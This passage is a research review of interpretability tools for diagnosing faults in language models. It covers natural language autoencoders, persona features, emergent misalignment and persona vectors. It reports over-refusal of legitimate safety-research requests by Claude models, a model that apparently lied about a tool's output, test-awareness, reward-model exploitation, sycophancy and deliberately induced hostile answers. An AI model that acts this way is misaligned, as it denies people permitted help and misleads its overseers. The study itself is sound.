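Here *h̄* is the average activation and *E* is the average over many examples. A reconstructor that always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Training cannot begin with plain copies of the model, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read text excerpts and write what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. This makes the descriptions readable from the start, but they begin as imitations of Claude's guesses.

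### From the descriptions to the training data

The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker on very slight evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning data contained examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such examples could learn to detect traces of translation in English text and answer in the original language. The researchers later found such examples.

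The model's answers revealed the fault, its activations suggested a hypothesis, and a search of the training data confirmed that the suspected examples existed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the behavior to subtle, misleading cues in the prompts. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, concludes that the autoencoder detected something that the surface text did not show, but the wording may have contained the cue even if a human reader would miss it.

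Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, states that the training data "caused" the fault, but the paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. The paper does not give the number of faulty examples or report that anyone retrained the model without them, which would have tested the hypothesis directly. Still, the researchers predicted an unusual kind of example before they found it, which is stronger evidence than picking the most plausible change from a list after the fact, as OpenAI's teams seem to have done with GPT-4o.

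The same paper describes another strange behavior, "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer to a mathematics problem, such as 24, and then wrote a wrong one, such as 48. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorized problems with incorrect answers, and they used the autoencoder to help check this.

### Whether a search for mismatched languages would have been enough

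A simpler method could probably have found the faulty translations. A standard program can identify the language of each prompt and answer in the training data and list the pairs that differ. Most of these pairs would be legitimate, such as requests for a translation, but someone could read a sample. Suppose a million examples include 30,000 legitimate mismatches and 2,000 faulty ones. A random sample of 100 of these mismatches would contain about six faulty examples, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 500.

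The fault itself suggests searching for mismatched languages, because the faulty examples also pair English prompts with answers in another language. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for goblins. Anthropic does not report whether anyone tried a language search first, or how long either method took or would have taken.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare their autoencoder with tools that answer specific questions about an activation. They argue that it is hard to imagine what question would have led a user of such tools to the same observation. The user would have to suspect something about Russian before asking. The argument does not apply to searching the data, which requires only knowing the symptom.

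The activations helped narrow the search to the model itself. Faults outside the weights had caused the Thai characters in Claude's answers and the language switches in Codex. In this case, a feature for Russia was active at the sixth word of the prompt, which a fault in token selection could not have caused. Running the model on different serving software could also have ruled out such a fault.

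### How far to trust the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders made false claims at a substantial rate across many texts, and further training did not reduce that rate. For example, when researchers applied one to the opening of a poem about a carrot, its description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

False claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. The Russian finding concerned a general theme and recurred at several tokens. However, the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it, and not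 for claims about what the model was representing.

The verbalizer is also a language model, so its descriptions may include details that the activation doesn't contain. This is a particular concern in the Russian case because Anthropic built its tool from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. If that snapshot had learned from the same faulty examples, the verbalizer might have been prone to describe English text as translated Russian. The sparse autoencoder's result is therefore valuable, because the autoencoder uses much simpler calculations and is less likely to add such details.

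*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. The paper used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and deliberately started one autoencoder with implausible statements. After training, this autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as those started with plausible statements, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. An accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a true description. Autoencoders in the same tests were more robust when the initial guesses contained irrelevant statements or had a particular emotional tone.

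The method's use is also limited by the compute it needs. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics chips. Once trained, the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for longer conversations, and programming sessions are often much longer. They also rule out applying the method to every token of a training run, although simpler tools such as sparse autoencoders might need little enough compute to do so.

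### The features behind a hostile persona

Researchers have also used activations to study faults that more closely resemble the public incidents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigates why training on insecure code can make a model broadly hostile, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Researchers deliberately created the fault by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each set containing either insecure code or bad advice on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers got a similar effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning.

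The researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the training to find out what had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million possible features, then selected the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most on the test questions. They steered the original model with each of these features by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model was writing, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misaligned answers.

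Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it activates mostly on speech by morally dubious characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it give malicious answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it suppressed them. The researchers propose that the model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. In their account, the model becomes broadly hostile because those characters are also hostile in other ways.

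When good and bad training examples were mixed, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active with only 5 percent bad examples, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and at 75 percent for code. This was the most useful finding for detecting faults, because a developer monitoring the feature would have had reason to inspect the data even when the evaluation showed no problem.

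That makes the feature a promising early warning, but its value depends on how often it also rises after harmless training. It perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the researchers' comparison, but all of those models had gone through short, narrow training, and an ordinary update changes far more of a model's behavior. The researchers call their case relatively straightforward because they already knew what the fault was, could reproduce it easily and had a version of the model without it. The fault was also easy to repair, since fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it.

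Later work supports the general account. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that several of the features that became less active after training on bad advice were associated with a helpful assistant. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

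Researchers could also use such features to study Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, by comparing their activity in Grok with and without the old instructions. xAI reported only experiments with the prompt.

### Tracing a bad answer to a feature

The features that change most during training do not necessarily cause the fault. A model fine-tuned on bad health advice may use its features for medicine far more than before, even though those features do not make its answers harmful. Comparing a model before and after training also requires an earlier version without the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that avoids both problems by comparing good and bad answers from the same model to the same prompt.

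Their method estimates how much each feature contributed to the probability of an answer:

$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d\bigr)$$

The first factor, which depends on the gradient *g*, measures how much a small increase in the feature would raise the log-probability of the answer. The second factor measures how much more active the feature is than usual. Here *a* is the feature's activation, *ā* is its average activation over many prompts and *d* is the feature's direction. The researchers calculate *δ* for the bad answer and subtract the value for the good one. The table shows this calculation for two invented features.

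| Invented feature | Activity above average | Effect per unit on the bad answer | Effect per unit on the good answer | Difference in *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Outrage | 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

The medicine feature is more active but favors neither answer, while the outrage feature makes the bad answer more likely and the good one less likely. The formula is approximate and works poorly when a feature's effect changes sharply with its strength. But by using it, the researchers avoid removing about two million features one at a time and rerunning the model for each.

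Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faults. They compared 35 pairs of answers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 features with the highest scores included more that could control the fault than did the 100 features whose activity had changed most.

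The same feature, which the researchers call "provocative", ranked first for both faults. Steering a separate, well-behaved model with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. Someone reading only the answers would probably have treated hostility and excessive agreement as unrelated problems.

Undesirable validation sounds much like the flattery of April 2025, but the post does not name either model, connect the second one with the GPT-4o update, or explain how that model acquired its fault. OpenAI had a suitable method seven months after the rollback, though the post does not show that the company used it to explain the incident.

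### Persona vectors as a check on training data

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for finding a vector in a model's activations that corresponds to a named trait, such as sycophancy. A program uses a written definition of the trait to create prompts that elicit sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of answers. To test whether the vector controls the trait, the researchers steer the model with it and check whether the answers become more flattering.

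The researchers tested the method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly for sycophancy, evil and a tendency to make up facts. The vector for evil became active before the model began a malicious answer, so a company could in principle monitor it during conversations. Anthropic mentions Bing's Sydney and Grok's MechaHitler as reasons for the work but did not examine either model. The researchers caused the faults they studied by training the models on data designed for the purpose, including mathematics problems with wrong answers.

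The method can also score training examples before training. The researchers applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots, and fine-tuned separate models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and randomly selected examples. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples for sycophancy became the most sycophantic. High scores still predicted the traits after another language model had filtered out examples that openly displayed them. Some examples that scored high for sycophancy were requests for romantic role-play, which a person checking for flattery might easily have overlooked.

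A check with persona vectors might have been useful for OpenAI's April 2025 update, but only if the company had thought to look for sycophancy, because a persona vector, like a behavioral test, requires a named trait. Unlike a behavioral test, it can identify suspicious training data before the company trains the model.

### Looking for a case in a released model

There appears to be no published case in which examining a model's internals first revealed a regression in a released model or was the main way of diagnosing one. The evidence for this is weak, because the search of research papers was limited and did not include a systematic check of news reports or of the system cards published later in 2026. Companies may also have used such methods without reporting them.

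| Study | Model | Fault | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers in the wrong language | Real training, before release |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and o3-mini | Broad misalignment | Created for the study |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Unnamed | Misalignment and undesirable validation | First created by fine-tuning on bad health information, second not stated |
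| Anthropic | Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Evil, sycophancy and made-up facts | Created for the study |

The closest case is OLMo 2, a language model whose developer published its training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that groups training examples by their effect on the model's activations. No one has to specify a fault in advance, but a person must then judge which groups look worrying. The researchers applied the method to OLMo 2's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and found a harmful behavior they call distractor-triggered compliance. As the name suggests, irrelevant material in a request makes the model more willing to comply.

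Nobody had planted this fault. The researchers also tested the suspected cause more directly than Anthropic did with the mistranslated examples. The harmful behavior fell by 63 percent when they removed the identified examples, by 78 percent when they switched the labels of the better and worse answers, and by 85 percent when they removed the contributions of problematic source models. But the fault came from OLMo 2's original training rather than a later update, and the paper does not present it as the cause of user complaints.

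Anthropic's system card describes another near case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told the company that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused some legitimate requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and found that rewording a request often avoided them. It concluded that the models were reacting to wording common in jailbreaks, such as long justifications for needing help.

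Anthropic then examined Opus 4.6, which still refused 14 percent of such requests, compared with about 60 percent for the earlier models. Features for harmful requests and deception became active while the model was processing the user's message, before it began to answer. This supports the explanation that the model had classified the request as harmful, rather than inventing an excuse afterwards. An outside user had detected the fault in released models, changes to the prompts suggested the cause, and the internals of a later model supported that explanation. Anthropic does not say whether models before those had refused less, so there is no evidence of a regression.

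### What the internals added

The best argument for interpretability is that a fault found before release never becomes an incident. Unpublicized successes of this kind may partly explain the lack of incidents solved through model internals. If Anthropic had released the model that answered distressed English speakers in Russian, users would have posted the replies within hours. But Anthropic already knew about the fault from the model's answers and could have delayed the release without knowing the cause.

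Examining the model's internals helped more in another case from the audit of Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the model a programming tool rigged to return 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. It appeared to be lying, and the first features the researchers found, which concerned bugs and deception, seemed to support that reading.

They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature influenced a particular output. It showed that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and had relied on that result more than on the tool's. The deception features activated only after the model had written the wrong report. This suggested two competing calculations rather than a plan to deceive. The answer alone could not distinguish these explanations, since both predict it, and they might require different repairs.

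Model internals can also show that a model recognizes a behavioral test, which makes the test's result less reliable. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model recognized it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. The percentages are not calibrated, but they fell, as expected, when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

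The argument against interpretability is that simpler methods were often enough. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, reports the criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis. It also cites a result that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A language search would probably have found the mistranslated examples, and rewording the prompts had already explained most of the refusals.

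Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared some of these approaches. They gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. This training had given the model dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor had to find their common cause. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 percent with other tools.

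The auditor often found the relevant documents almost immediately when it could search only the pre-training data, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. It did worse when it could search all the training data, because it usually searched data from later stages of training, which did not contain those documents. In that case, the autoencoder improved its results. Developers have their own training data, so the experiment suggests that reading activations is most useful to them when they do not know what to search for or where.

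Some faults may also not be traceable to particular training examples. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery to a shift in the balance of reward signals, which a search for bad training examples would not reveal. But the company could have tested that explanation without examining activations, by comparing reward scores as it later did in the goblin case.
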